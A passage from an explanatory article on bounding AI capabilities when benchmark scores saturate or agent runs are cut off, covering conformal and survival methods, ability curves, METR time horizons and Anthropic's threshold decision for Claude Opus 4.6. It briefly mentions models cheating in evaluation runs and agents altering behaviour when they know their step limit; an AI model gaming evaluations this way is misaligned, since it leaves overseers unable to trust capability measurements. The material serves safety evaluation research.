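More data of the same kind don't help either if the ceiling share (the fraction of calibration cases at the ceiling) is above α, because the allowed number of ceiling cases grows with n but always stays slightly below αn. Even a ceiling share a little below α can produce an infinite limit in a small sample. If 8% of a large population of models are at the ceiling and an evaluator draws 99 models at random, there is about a 27% chance that at least ten of those drawn are at the ceiling, which makes the limit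 infinite.

In the earlier example, 15% of the population was at the ceiling. An upper limit of 200, or of 2,000, contains the whole recorded interval only for the other 85%. By Lemma 2.3, its worst-case coverage is 85%, so no method, conformal or otherwise, can guarantee 90% coverage with a finite limit that applies to the whole population.

However, an evaluator can set different limits for different kinds of model. Liu and colleagues describe a local version of their method, which divides the cases into fixed groups by their inputs and calibrates each group separately, so the counting rule applies within each group. A group of small models might have no ceiling cases and get a finite upper limit. Safety evaluators most need a finite upper limit for the strongest models, but those models are likely to be in a group where almost every case is at the ceiling.

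Medical statisticians have a similar problem when many patients are still alive at the end of a study. *Dynamic prediction intervals for survival times* (2026) reports that, in simulations of conformal intervals, upper limits remained difficult to estimate under medium and heavy censoring. Some were infinite, and the paper cut these off at a fixed time in its comparisons.

### Why clipped scores still give a valid lower limit

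An evaluator who ignores the ceiling and treats every recorded score S = min(Y, c) as the true ability still gets a valid lower limit. For each calibration model, compute f(X) − S, which is always finite. Let r be the k-th smallest of these errors, and let the lower limit for a new model be L = f(X) − r. The usual argument about ranks shows that the new model's recorded score is at least L with probability 1 − α or more. Since true ability is never below the recorded score,

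P(Y ≥ L) ≥ P(S ≥ L) ≥ 1 − α.

*Conformal prediction regions for dependent censored lifetimes* (2026) applies the same reasoning to several related lifetimes at once. If analysts treat each censored lifetime as ending when it was censored, the lower limit remains valid but is conservative.

The lower limit is conservative because clipping can only increase the errors, measured as predicted ability minus recorded score. Suppose a calibration model has a true ability of 170, a predicted ability of 145 and a recorded score of 150. Its error is −5, but would have been −25 without the ceiling. If r is 12, both errors are below r, so clipping this model's score doesn't affect the limit. The limit becomes more conservative when the predicted abilities are far above the ceiling, because clipping then makes accurate predictions look much too high.

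A lower limit L of this kind exceeds the ceiling c with probability at most α, because whenever L is above c, the recorded score must be below L, and the score falls below L with probability at most α. *Conformal prediction regions for dependent censored lifetimes* gives a corresponding bound for lifetimes, with the latest possible censoring time in place of c.

Once the new model has taken the test and reached the ceiling, the evaluator has a better lower limit than L. Without noise, the score proves that Y ≥ c, and this doesn't depend on past models or on exchangeability. With a finite test, the evaluator has to lower the limit to allow for luck. The conformal lower limit L is more useful before the test, or for a model that has taken only other tests.

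### Showing danger and ruling it out

Safety policies often specify a level of capability, T, at which a developer must add safeguards. A lower bound at or above T shows that the model has reached that level, but the developer needs an upper bound below T to show that it hasn't. A score below the maximum can provide either bound, while a perfect score can provide only a lower bound.

A perfect score is good evidence that the model has crossed the threshold T if T is at or below the ceiling. If T is above the ceiling, the model could be on either side of it, and more items of the same difficulty can't settle which. A developer who wants to rule out a dangerous capability therefore needs a test that the model partly fails.

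A step limit on agent runs reverses the safety implications, because it hides how slow an agent is. A run stopped after eight hours shows that the agent needed more than eight hours on that attempt, which is mildly reassuring. To show that an agent can reliably finish a dangerous task within a given time, the evaluator needs an upper bound on its time to success. By the counting rule, that bound is finite at 90% coverage only if the evaluator stopped at most nine of 99 calibration runs. Survival methods that assume more about the cut-offs can sometimes do better.

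### The decision on Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6, a new language model, had crossed its AI R&D-4 threshold. A model crosses this threshold if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. Anthropic had built tests to rule this out. A low score would show that a model was below the threshold, and a high score would call for closer scrutiny.

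According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model had saturated most of the automated tests, so they no longer helped to rule out the threshold. Some of the results were:

| Test | Result | Test's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level machine-learning code | 190× (427× with experimental software around the model) | 100× |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 34× | 4× |
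| Second suite of research tasks | 0.612 | 0.6 |
| Writing a compiler, complex tests | 65.8% | 90% |
| Forecasting a time series, hard version | error of 5.86 | error of 5.3 or less |

"Saturated" here means that scores had passed the line, not that they had reached the highest value the tests could record. A speed-up has no maximum, and a score of 0.612 was only just over the line. The model also fell short on the last two tests, although Anthropic lists only the forecasting task as an exception in its summary of the first suite. Scores below the line counted against the capability, but there was no similar rule for interpreting scores above it. They showed only that the model could do tasks at least that hard, which is the kind of conclusion that a ceiling permits.

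The model did reach the ceiling of one cybersecurity benchmark. It solved close to 100% of the challenges in Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises, when given thirty attempts at each. In internal testing, Anthropic also saw signs of hacking abilities that its evaluations did not capture. But its policy set no formal threshold for cyber capabilities, so Anthropic did not rely on these tests to show that the model was below one.

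The automated tests could not settle the question of research automation, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software and tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". It reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and gave the final count as none out of 16.

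METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the same survey when it reviewed a later Anthropic report. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that one of the five never directly answered that the threshold had not been met. A more basic problem was that the lowest available answer, "unlikely", meant any probability below 50%. Each such answer is an interval-valued outcome, so even if all 16 employees had chosen it, their average probability could have been anywhere between 0% and 50%. METR also objected that Anthropic had followed up only with employees whose answers implied higher risk, though METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them.

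Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but described its position as a "gray zone" and the case for this conclusion as weaker than for any earlier model. At AI R&D-4, its policy requires a certain standard of security and a written case that the risks from a misaligned model are acceptable. The model was already under that security standard, and Anthropic wrote a report on sabotage risks to meet the second requirement in case its conclusion was wrong. A developer who accepts the lower-bound view would do much the same, applying the safeguards whenever the evidence cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. This was manageable at AI R&D-4, but it would be harder at the next threshold, where Anthropic expects to need much stronger safeguards.

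### Whether the view discards too much

Critics can object that evaluators know more about a model than its score. Nobody believes that a model with full marks on a school arithmetic test might have unlimited ability. A new model usually resembles its recent predecessors, and its developer knows how much computing power went into it. An interval that runs to infinity uses none of this information. It is also the same for a model that barely reaches the ceiling as for one far beyond it, so it is little help to someone who has to decide about both.

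Proponents can reply that the score cannot distinguish between values above the ceiling, but that they don't consider all of those values equally likely. Anyone who has other knowledge can add it as an explicit assumption. An evaluator who is confident that no current model has an ability above 200 can replace infinity with 200 in the calculation. The upper limit may then only repeat the assumption, as it did with the $400,000 cap on incomes, but readers will know where the number came from.

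The income data also show why an assumption that narrows the interval is hard to check. Across the 16 groups that Liu and colleagues examined, the 90% intervals based on imputed incomes contained the whole recorded bracket for only 77% to 87% of people. This doesn't prove that the imputed incomes were wrong, because an interval can contain a person's true income without containing the whole bracket. The survey never recorded these people's exact incomes, so nobody can use it to check whether the narrower intervals were accurate. Similarly, an evaluator who assumes a value for the ability of models above the ceiling can't check it until someone builds a harder test.

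The Opus 4.6 case supports both sides. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had only the evidence in Anthropic's original risk report. Other information largely persuaded it, including its own evaluations and the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. So outside knowledge justified an upper bound that the saturated tests could not. But the evidence from public use came too late to inform Anthropic's decision to release the model.

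## The view that knowing how runs were cut off recovers more

Evaluators who stop an agent at a step limit chose that limit, so they know why the run ended there and which other runs went on for longer. Proponents of this view use that knowledge to get tighter bounds than clipped results alone allow. Their method, conformal survival analysis, uses past cases to predict the time until an event, such as a patient's death. It works even when observation of some cases ended before the event. Here the underlying capability T is an agent's time to success, and the evaluator records min(T, C), where C is the cut-off.

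### Lower bounds from late cut-offs

Most of these methods give a lower predictive bound, a number L(X) computed from the inputs X of a new case such that

P(T ≥ L(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

As with benchmark scores, clipped times give a valid lower bound, but it may be far too low. For example, an agent whose time to success is exponentially distributed with a mean of 100 minutes needs at least 10.5 minutes in 90% of runs. If evaluators stop its runs at random times, also exponentially distributed but with a mean of 25 minutes, the 90% lower bound from clipped times is only 2.1 minutes.

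Candès and colleagues prove that nobody can improve on this without further information about the cut-offs. They add the probability that a case has a late cut-off. They also assume conditionally independent censoring, meaning that among cases with the same inputs, C carries no information about T. One version of their method produces a 90% bound as follows.

1. On the training cases, fit a predictor q(X) of the 10th percentile of T.
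2. Choose a threshold c₀ without looking at the calibration cases.
3. Keep only the calibration cases with C ≥ c₀, and replace each time with min(T, c₀).
4. For each remaining case, compute the error q(X) − min(T, c₀) and give it the weight 1/P(C ≥ c₀ | X).
5. Find the smallest value η such that errors up to η hold at least 90% of the total weight. The total includes the new case's own weight, with its error set to infinity.
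6. Report L(X) = q(X) − η, or c₀ if that is smaller.

After step 3, the analyst knows every remaining value exactly. A case whose event came before c₀ has its true time, and every other case has the value c₀.

The weights correct for the selection. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of programming and hacking tasks, and evaluators allow at least 200 steps on 80% of the programming runs but only 20% of the hacking runs. If c₀ is 200 and there are 100 runs of each kind, 80 programming runs and 20 hacking runs remain after selection. Weighting each remaining programming run by 1/0.8 = 1.25 and each remaining hacking run by 1/0.2 = 5 restores the balance, because 80 × 1.25 and 20 × 5 both equal 100.

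This works only if every kind of case has some chance of a cut-off at or after c₀, a condition called overlap. If c₀ is 200 steps and evaluators never allow that many on hacking tasks, weighting cannot make up for the missing runs. Candès and colleagues point out that analysts can always restore overlap by lowering c₀, but the bound can never exceed c₀. A higher c₀ loses less to clipping but leaves fewer cases and larger weights. They therefore try several values on the training cases and pick the one with the highest average bound.

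Analysts often have to estimate the probability of a late cut-off. The bound is then doubly robust, meaning that in large samples it is approximately valid if either the estimated probability or the predicted percentile is accurate. If the cut-offs are random and don't depend on the inputs, all the weights are equal and the guarantee holds exactly in samples of any size.

Candès and colleagues simulated survival times in four settings, with 200 datasets for each and a 90% coverage target. Standard statistical models, including the Cox model common in medicine, missed the target in most cases. Bounds from clipped times exceeded the target but were close to zero. The new method's coverage was almost exactly 90%.

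They also applied it to 14,861 people in Britain who had tested positive for COVID-19. Only 484 had died of it by the day of the analysis, so about 97% of the survival times were censored. They used a threshold of 14 days and a 99% target. They could not compute the exact coverage from the censored data, but they could calculate limits on it. Coverage was at least the share of people whose recorded time reached the bound, and at most one minus the share who died before it. Both figures were close to 99%. Heavy censoring did little harm because the bound concerned only the first 14 days. Evaluators can calculate the same limits for an agent's runs.

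### Cut-offs that vary widely or go unrecorded

A single threshold works badly when cut-offs differ greatly between kinds of case. If evaluators allow 500 steps on programming tasks and 20 on puzzles, a threshold of 500 excludes every puzzle run, and a threshold of 20 keeps every bound at or below 20 steps. *Conformalized survival analysis with adaptive cutoffs* (Gui, Hore and colleagues, 2022) lets the threshold vary with the inputs. The predictor gives a range of percentiles for each case, and the method looks for the highest percentile that can serve as a lower bound. To test a percentile, it uses the calibration cases whose cut-off came no earlier than the value predicted for them at that percentile, since those cases show whether the event came before the predicted value. The weighted share of such early events estimates the miss rate, and the method raises the percentile as far as it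 can without this estimate exceeding α.

The guarantee is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that with high probability over the draw of the calibration data, the bound's coverage for new cases is close to the target or above it. In four simulated settings with one input variable, the fixed threshold gave more conservative bounds than an adaptive one, especially where cut-offs or survival times differed sharply between subgroups. The simplest adaptive version was unstable in two settings because its candidate bounds could fall at times that few cut-offs reached. Gui and colleagues fixed this by capping each candidate at a time that a reasonable share of cut-offs would reach, about one in seven with 1,000 calibration cases.

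Both methods require the cut-off for every case, including those in which the event came first. Hospitals often lack it, because nobody can know when a patient who died would have left the study. An agent's step limit is always on record, but some runs end in a crash, and a successful run doesn't show when it would have crashed. Candès and colleagues suggest putting a lower bound on the time to whichever comes first, which for an agent means success or a crash. Success can't come earlier than that, so the bound also holds for the time to success, although frequent crashes make it low.

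When the event comes before the cut-off, the cut-off is missing from the data. In *Doubly Robust Conformalized Survival Analysis with Right-Censored Data*, Sesia and Svetnik (2024) fill it in by drawing a plausible later cut-off from a fitted model of the cut-offs. They then apply one of the methods above to the completed data. Their bound is doubly robust in large samples, but they consider their finite-sample guarantee too loose to be useful by itself.

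Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformalized Survival Analysis for General Right-Censored Data*, avoid filling in missing cut-offs. One of their methods calibrates only on uncensored cases, weighting each by the inverse of its probability of being uncensored. These cases tend to have short times, so the method overestimates the miss rate and gives a conservative bound. A refined version adds back the censored cases that make the bound less conservative. The guarantee holds in finite samples, apart from an allowance for errors in the weights. Analysts can estimate the weights directly because the data show which cases are censored. Ren, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Survival Counterfactuals Prediction for General Right-Censored Data*, aim to replace the PAC guarantee with an exact one when predicting survival under different treatments.

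### Finite upper limits

An upper limit on T, which would show how soon an agent is likely to succeed, is much harder to obtain. Holmes and Marandon (2024), in *Two-sided conformalized survival analysis*, note that when all cases share one cut-off, the only upper limit valid for every distribution is infinity. They still find finite limits for some cases. They first use a classifier to test whether the new case resembles past cases whose event came before the cut-off. If it clearly does, they calibrate a two-sided interval on those past cases. Otherwise they report only a lower bound. The method requires exchangeable cases but no assumption about why some were censored.

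The guarantee is marginal, so it can be much weaker for the runs that receive a finite upper limit. In an invented example with a 90% target, half of all runs hit the step limit. The classifier may wrongly select 5% of these, or 2.5 runs in every 100. If it correctly selects a fifth of the other half, or 10 in every 100, then one in five finite upper limits belongs to a run that will hit the step limit. Holmes and Marandon recommend their method only when censoring is light or moderate.

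Predicting only up to some maximum time also helps. In *Conformal predictive intervals in survival analysis*, Qin, Piao and colleagues (2024) build two-sided intervals by resampling the data, but with the Cox model their intervals can't extend past the longest event time observed. When censoring is heavy, they suggest predicting the smaller of T and that longest time. In *Conformal prediction for censored life history data*, Mao (2026) fixes a horizon in advance, such as one year, and predicts only what happens before it. The data can then support both ends of the interval, provided that every kind of case has some chance of being observed up to the horizon.

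Mao also uses incomplete records, because an analyst can often tell whether an interval has failed before knowing the outcome. Suppose the interval for a patient's days at home over the next year runs from 100 to 200. Once the patient has spent 201 days at home, the final count must fall above the interval. In Mao's simulations, including records that already settled the question made intervals narrower at similar coverage. For an agent, the outcome could be the number of milestones it reaches within 200 steps, and a run that crashes halfway may already have passed the upper limit.

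### What a step limit hides

The success rate at a limit of c steps, P(T ≤ c), never falls as c increases. A slower agent is less capable, so a lower bound on T is an upper bound on capability. If the 90% bound for a dangerous type of task is 100 steps, the agent will need at least 100 steps on at least 90% of such tasks, which helps safety evaluators rule out a fast attack.

Some runs would never succeed, however many steps the evaluator allowed, because the agent lacks a necessary skill or has committed to a wrong approach. For these runs, T is infinite. Lower bounds remain valid, since infinity is larger than any L. But if more than 10% of runs would never succeed, no finite upper bound can have 90% coverage, even if the evaluator has unlimited time. When a run hits the step limit, the evaluator can't tell whether it would have succeeded with more steps.

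Evaluators who stop runs that look stuck violate the assumption of independent censoring, because they will mostly stop runs with a long or infinite T. An agent that submits a wrong answer also ends its run for reasons connected with T. If the task allows only one submission, the evaluator should record T as infinite, not as censored. Under a token limit, an agent in difficulty may write more at each step and so reach the limit after fewer steps. If T is measured in steps, the cut-off then depends on how the run is going. The evaluator can avoid this by measuring T in tokens.

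### One shared limit or several random ones

In the simplest case, evaluators give all runs the same limit. A constant limit is independent of T, so the independence condition holds automatically. But there is no overlap beyond the limit, because the probability of a later cut-off is zero and the weight, one divided by that probability, is undefined. With c₀ at the shared limit, every run stays in the calibration set with the same weight, so the method of Candès and colleagues reduces to ordinary conformal prediction on clipped times. A benchmark's ceiling causes the same problem because it is the same for every model that takes the test.

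Evaluators can reach further by varying the limits at random. In an invented example, an agent completes a dangerous hacking task within 50 steps in 2% of runs, within 100 steps in 5% and within 200 steps in 9%. The evaluators, who don't know these rates, can afford 400 runs with an average limit of 100 steps. They could set every limit at 100. Or they could draw each limit at random, choosing 50 with probability 1/2, 100 with probability 1/4 and 200 with probability 1/4, which gives the same average. If the limits and successes occur in exactly the expected proportions, the random limits produce these results:

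| Steps to success | Successes seen | Probability of a long enough limit | Weight | Weighted share of 400 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 50 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 2% |
| 51 to 100 | 6 | 1/2 | 2 | 3% |
| 101 to 200 | 4 | 1/4 | 4 | 4% |

The unweighted success rate is 18 out of 400, or 4.5%, which mixes the results of three different limits. The weighted shares add up to 9%, the correct success rate at 200 steps. With the common limit, the evaluators would see 20 successes and learn that the rate at 100 steps is about 5%. They would know only that the rate at 200 steps is somewhere between 5% and 100%.

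The lower predictive bound also improves. When no inputs distinguish the runs, the 90% bound from n clipped times is the m-th smallest, where m is (n+1)/10 rounded down. With the common limit, m is 40. Only 20 runs succeeded, so the 40th smallest clipped time, and therefore the bound, is 100 steps. With random limits and c₀ at 200, the evaluators keep the 100 runs with the longest limit, and m is 10. Nine of these runs succeeded, so the bound is 200 steps. One more success would have lowered it to the time of the slowest success.

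However, estimates at short budgets are less precise. The standard error of the success rate at 100 steps rises from 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points, because only half of the runs have a limit that long. The rate at 200 steps, which is estimated from 100 runs, has a standard error of 2.9 points. Neither design shows what happens after 200 steps or gives a finite upper limit on T.

A high bound can also be less reassuring than it looks. If an attacker runs 20 copies of this agent and their successes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds within 100 steps is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

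Random limits also require that the agent not change its behaviour because of them. An agent that knows it has only 50 steps may rush or take risks that it would avoid with 200. Its time to success then depends on the limit, even though the limit is random. Evaluators can prevent this by not telling the agent its limit.

### Counting samples until an unsafe output

Researchers have already used their control over cut-offs to study language models. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) asks how many responses a model must generate to a given prompt before one is unsafe. A well-trained model may produce an unsafe response only once in a million attempts, so most tests of practical length will end without one. A higher number is better, and a lower bound on it tells developers how many attempts will probably pass without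 an unsafe response.

The researchers had a fixed total number of responses to divide among the calibration prompts. They decided at random whether to sample each prompt. A selected prompt got enough attempts to reach a chosen percentile of its predicted time, up to a maximum M, and the others got none. Giving every prompt the same small allowance would often have ended sampling before the candidate bound, and those samples would have done little to test it. A prompt with selection probability π has weight 1/π.

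They choose the probabilities that minimise the average weight without exceeding the budget. As long as no probability reaches 1, π is proportional to 1/√f, where f is the planned number of attempts. A prompt with four times as many planned attempts is therefore half as likely to be selected. The researchers must fix the plan before sampling begins. If they extended sampling on prompts that looked risky, the cut-offs would depend on the responses and the guarantee would fail.

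Because they know the selection probabilities, their guarantee doesn't depend on the accuracy of the predictor. It does depend on the largest weight, γ. With n calibration prompts, the coverage is at least

1 − α − √((2γ² + 5) · ln(1/δ) / n)

with probability 1 − δ over the calibration data. For 20,000 prompts, a largest weight of 10 and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.175. A nominal 90% bound then has a proven coverage of only about 72%.

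Actual coverage was much better than this in their main experiment, which used about 99,000 sentence openings from a toxicity dataset and some 30 million responses from Llama 3.2 1B, a small model released in 2024. Coverage stayed close to 90% at every budget, and the bounds rose as the budget grew. When the researchers drew the limits at random without regard to the prompt, small budgets gave invalid and highly variable bounds, because the long limits did not reliably go to the prompts that needed them.

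An automatic classifier decided which responses were toxic, so the result concerns the classifier's judgements, not people's. The guarantee is also marginal, so a developer who picks out the prompts with the highest bounds can't assume 90% coverage for that group. The calibration cases are prompts given to one model, which is why there are so many. They support a bound for that model on new prompts from the same source, but not for a different model.

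### How success rises with the budget

How much a limit matters depends on how many of the stopped runs would have succeeded if they had continued. In cybersecurity tests by AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, each doubling of the token budget per attempt raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports a similar pattern for seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Their performance did not plateau as the budget grew.

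Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of runs, the rest hit the budget limit, and each doubling of the budget adds five percentage points. One in eight of the stopped runs would then succeed with twice the budget. This pattern can't continue indefinitely, because a success rate can't exceed 100%, but results up to the largest budget don't show where it ends. AISI also cautions that its samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely and that the curves and plateaus could shift with more data.

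A fixed budget affects long tasks most. For 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI compared the time a human needs with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve the task. Longer tasks required more tokens, though the number varied considerably, and a typical run needs more than these minimums. The budget may therefore explain part of an agent's decline on long tasks. Evaluators could use human completion time as an input to a conformal predictor and to decide which tasks should get larger budgets.

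More tokens don't help on every task. According to The Decoder's account of AISI's research, every model reached a plateau within the standard budget on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical tasks. The gains were largest where agents could check their own work, for example by running code. Newer models also gained more from large budgets than older ones, so evaluators who rely on results from older models may underestimate how much a token limit lowers a new model's score.

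Lifting the token limit can create the opposite problem by pushing scores too close to the benchmark's ceiling. AISI caps runs in its suite of narrow cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens. Even with this cap, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in the suite, which goes up to 12 hours of human work. Without the cap, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate an 80% time horizon, which is the human completion time of tasks that a model completes with 80% probability. The cap keeps scores below the ceiling by counting as failures some runs that would have succeeded with more tokens.

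## The view that a fitted ability curve supplies an upper bound

An agent's success rate usually falls gradually as tasks get harder, so a few failures on the hardest tasks are a clue to where the rate would fall further. Proponents of this view fit a curve to the agent's successes and failures at all levels of difficulty and use it to estimate the agent's ability. The interval around that estimate can have a finite upper end even when that end lies beyond the hardest task in the test. Capability here means ability on a scale with no upper limit, which some evaluators express in hours of human work.

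### Ability and difficulty on one scale

The curve comes from item response theory, which educational testers use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. In its two-parameter form, a model with ability θ answers an item of difficulty b correctly with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

When ability equals difficulty, p is 50%. The slope a sets how quickly p rises as ability increases. With a = 1, a model one unit above an item's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and a model four units above it succeeds 98% of the time.

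Statisticians measure how precisely an answer locates θ by its information, which for one item is a²p(1−p). Information is greatest when p is 50% and approaches zero as p approaches 100%, because an evaluator learns little from an answer that was almost certain in advance. The information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the estimated ability is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. For n items of equal difficulty,

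SE = 1 / (a√(n·p(1−p))).

With 200 such items and a = 1, the results are:

| Correct answers | Estimated ability, in units above item difficulty | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (50%) | 0 | 0.14 |
| 180 (90%) | 2.20 | 0.24 |
| 196 (98%) | 3.89 | 0.51 |
| 199 (99.5%) | 5.29 | 1.00 |
| 200 (100%) | infinite | undefined |

Near the ceiling, n·p(1−p) is roughly the number of wrong answers, so precision depends on the number of failures. Four failures give a standard error of about 1/√4 = 0.5. To reduce it to 0.16, an evaluator would need about 2,000 items of this difficulty, or about 160 harder items that the model gets right half the time.

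The estimate depends on whether those few failures are real. If two of the four came from wrong answer keys, the model should have had 198 correct answers, and its estimated ability would rise from 3.89 to 4.60, a change larger than the standard error.

### What a prior adds to a perfect score

Maximum likelihood, the usual way to estimate θ, picks the ability that makes the observed answers most probable. The probability of 200 correct answers is p²⁰⁰, which keeps rising as θ increases, so no finite ability maximises it. The exact method for perfect scores still gives a 95% lower limit of 98.5% on the success rate, which corresponds to an ability of 4.19. As in the lower-bound view, it gives no finite upper limit on ability.

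A Bayesian analyst can close the interval for ability at the top by using a prior, a probability distribution for what the analyst believed about the model's ability before the test. At very high abilities, the likelihood p²⁰⁰ is nearly flat while the prior keeps falling, so the combined distribution has a peak and a finite upper limit.

In an invented example, analysts use a model's predecessors to estimate its ability. They all choose a normal distribution centered on 4 but disagree about how wide it should be. The model then answers all 200 items correctly.

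| Standard deviation of prior | 95% upper limit before the test | 95% upper limit after the test | 95% lower limit after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 8.6 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 10.6 | 12.5 | 5.1 |

The perfect score raises the upper limit in every row because stronger models are always more likely than weaker ones to get full marks. The upper limit is finite only because of the prior, so analysts who disagreed before the test still disagree by about as much afterwards. The lower limits are much closer together because the test does provide evidence about them.

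### Many benchmarks on one scale

Harder tests can provide the missing evidence. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI developed with researchers from Google DeepMind, places about 200 models and 40 benchmarks on a common scale. It gives each model a single capability number and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and predicts scores with an S-shaped curve like the one above. A model that scores 100% on an old benchmark may score 40% on a newer one. Its position on the index then depends mainly on the newer score, and the upper limit on its ability comes from tasks it failed.

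A fitted ability curve supplies an upper bound only if one number can describe a model's capability, which Epoch AI itself calls an oversimplification. A model's abilities can differ widely. GPT-6 Astra, for example, got a near-perfect score in mathematics but produced unacceptable office work. If a model is at the ceiling of every hacking benchmark, its failures on writing tasks may give its general index a finite upper limit, but they are poor evidence of a limit on its hacking ability.

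A toy calculation with Epoch's public code shows how quickly a single benchmark loses precision near the top. It assumes that scores scatter around the fitted curve by a constant amount, and divides this scatter by the curve's slope to get the uncertainty in capability. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath puts a model at 161.6 ± 0.75 on the index, while a score of 95% puts it at 176 ± 4. The slope is proportional to p(1−p), where p is the score, so it is about five times smaller at 95% (0.0475) than at 50% (0.25). This accounts for the whole increase in uncertainty.

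Real scores vary less near the ceiling, so the calculation probably overstates the loss of precision. If the random choice of items were the only source of noise, the uncertainty would grow by a factor of about 2.3 instead of five. At a score of 100%, the interval for ability has no finite upper end under either assumption.

### How METR fits a time horizon

METR uses a more easily interpreted unit, the time a human expert needs for a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure, and its main steps are as follows.

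1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length t. If it has no reliable times, it uses an estimate.
2. The AI model attempts each task in several independent runs, each with a token and time limit. METR looks for runs in which the model cheated and checks whether its token budget was sufficient.
3. METR fits a curve for the probability of success, p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t))).
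4. The fitted value h is the 50% time horizon, because p is 50% when t equals h.

This is the item response formula with log h as ability, log t as difficulty and β as the slope. The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate, such as h·(1/4)^(1/β) for 80%.

A 12-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for 12 hours, or that it has an even chance of succeeding on each 12-hour task. METR found that on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated runs on one task are therefore much less informative than runs on different tasks, and the number of long tasks limits how precisely METR can measure a strong model.

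Evaluators who have only a model's overall score cannot estimate h and β separately. In such cases, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) assumes a slope of about 0.6, the average from METR's own tasks. The paper warns of large errors when a horizon is far from the benchmark's median task length, which is the case for a model with a nearly perfect score.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the longest tasks

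Opus 4.6, whose research abilities Anthropic had struggled to bound, was also close to the ceiling of METR's task suite. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its 50% horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks with estimated lengths above eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four that it solved reliably. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because the suite had few very long tasks and researchers had often guessed how long people would need for them.

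The upper end of the interval is 5.5 times the estimate, and the lower end is less than half the estimate. The suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the upper end is more than twice the length of any task the model attempted.

Results in a March research note from METR (2026) imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes for Opus 4.6. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the fitted curve then predicts a success rate of about 37% on 30-hour tasks and 20% on 120-hour tasks. METR could observe the first part of this decline, but the curve below about 37% is extrapolation.

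Adding long tasks narrows the interval. In January, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number taking eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it posted a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

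Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented METR's next update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The new suite has tasks far longer than the old ones and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons now double roughly every 3.6 months.

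At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year. Even if the longest tasks in a suite are five times the best model's horizon, the horizon will reach them in a little over eight months. The update also shows that a long horizon on tasks with checkable answers may not carry over to work that needs judgement. Newsroom America notes that when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR staff considered none of the results useful.

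### What the intervals guarantee

METR computes its intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap, not a conformal method. The bootstrap simulates drawing new data by randomly drawing families of similar tasks from the suite, with repeats allowed, then tasks within each family and attempts within each task. It refits the curve and repeats the process many times. The 95% interval contains the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

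The bootstrap estimates how much the horizon would vary if METR had drawn a different set of tasks from the same distribution. With many task families and a correct curve, the coverage should be close to 95%. But this coverage isn't guaranteed for a finite number of tasks, or for any number if the curve has the wrong shape. Conformal prediction avoids both conditions by using the actual errors on past cases. METR fits each model separately and never adjusts its intervals to match earlier errors. The bootstrap also resamples only observed results, so a model that succeeded in every run would succeed in every resample.

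The January change of suite provides a rough check, because METR published old and new estimates for seven models. All figures are in minutes.

| Model | Old estimate | Old 95% interval | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 110 to 1,268 | 320 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 68 to 281 | 214 |
| o3 | 94 | 48 to 165 | 121 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 44 to 144 | 101 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 28 to 94 | 60 |
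| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 4.0 to 16.1 | 3.6 |
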